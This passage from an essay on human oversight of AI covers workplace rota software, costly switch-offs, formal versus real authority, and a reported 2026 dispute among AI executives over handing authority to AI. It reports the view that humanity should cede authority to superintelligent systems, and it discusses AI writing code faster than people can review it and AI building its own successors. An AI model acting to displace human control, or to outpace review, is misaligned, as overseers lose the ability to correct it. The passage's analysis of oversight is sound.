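| Overrule | Can edit one rota | Can change the rule for all shops | Can change the program in an update |
| Switch off | None | Can cancel the contract | Can end the service |

Many company policies make the shop manager the "human in the loop", but she has the least power over the system. She can correct one assistant's Saturday schedule but can't stop the program from making the same mistake next week. The supplier has no authority over the assistant, but an update can change working hours in every shop that uses the program. Changing the model could likewise have changed how Luna, the AI agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, treated its staff. But Andon Labs could question Luna and reject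 its recommendations, so the company had far more power over its agent than most employers have over software they rent.

The power to switch a system off is worth less if switching it off is expensive. Aghion and Tirole call a related arrangement "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without approval, and the boss can reverse the decision later at a cost, so she steps in only when the loss is larger than that cost. If the rota program saves two hours a week in each of 100 shops and the chain has cut those hours from its managers' contracts, going back to handmade rotas would cost about £187,000 a year, plus retraining. A rational head office will therefore tolerate any fault that costs it less than this, even if the fault costs the staff more.

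A supplier's control over its own AI is also becoming harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September and speed up the development of the next model. Like the supervisor with 500 decisions, the people who review that code have limited time to check it. They can still choose what to build and refuse to release it. But if the amount of code grows faster than the time they have to read it, they will rely more on tests, some of which AI may also have written.

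### The dispute of November 2026

Late in 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much people should leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view draw an analogy to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

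Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research teams and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". He has also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

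Rivals objected, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

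Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already urged an audience at Harvard in October to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the argument as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, a week before the Axios report, and noted that the views were his own.

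Amodei replied the day the report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting.

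The two sides may be closer than they sound. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position. Amodei also wants limits on AI that builds its own successors, since it could advance faster than people can control. All of these companies sell systems that take over increasingly complex work, and all benefit when customers trust them. That is a reason to give more weight to what their products allow than to what their leaders say about agency.

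Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs, but managing workers can involve both at once. Writing a rota is a task that a program can complete on its own, but it also means exercising authority over the assistant who has to work on Saturday. She did not choose the program's goal the way a passenger chooses a car's destination. The rivals' phrase "human control" is just as ambiguous, since it could describe a manager who investigates every proposed dismissal or one who has 36 seconds for each.

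Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worries less about rogue machines than about a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people would keep their formal authority but lose real authority, because they could no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one. An AI company could address part of that worry in its own products by letting employers and their workers see the reasons for a decision and get it reversed.
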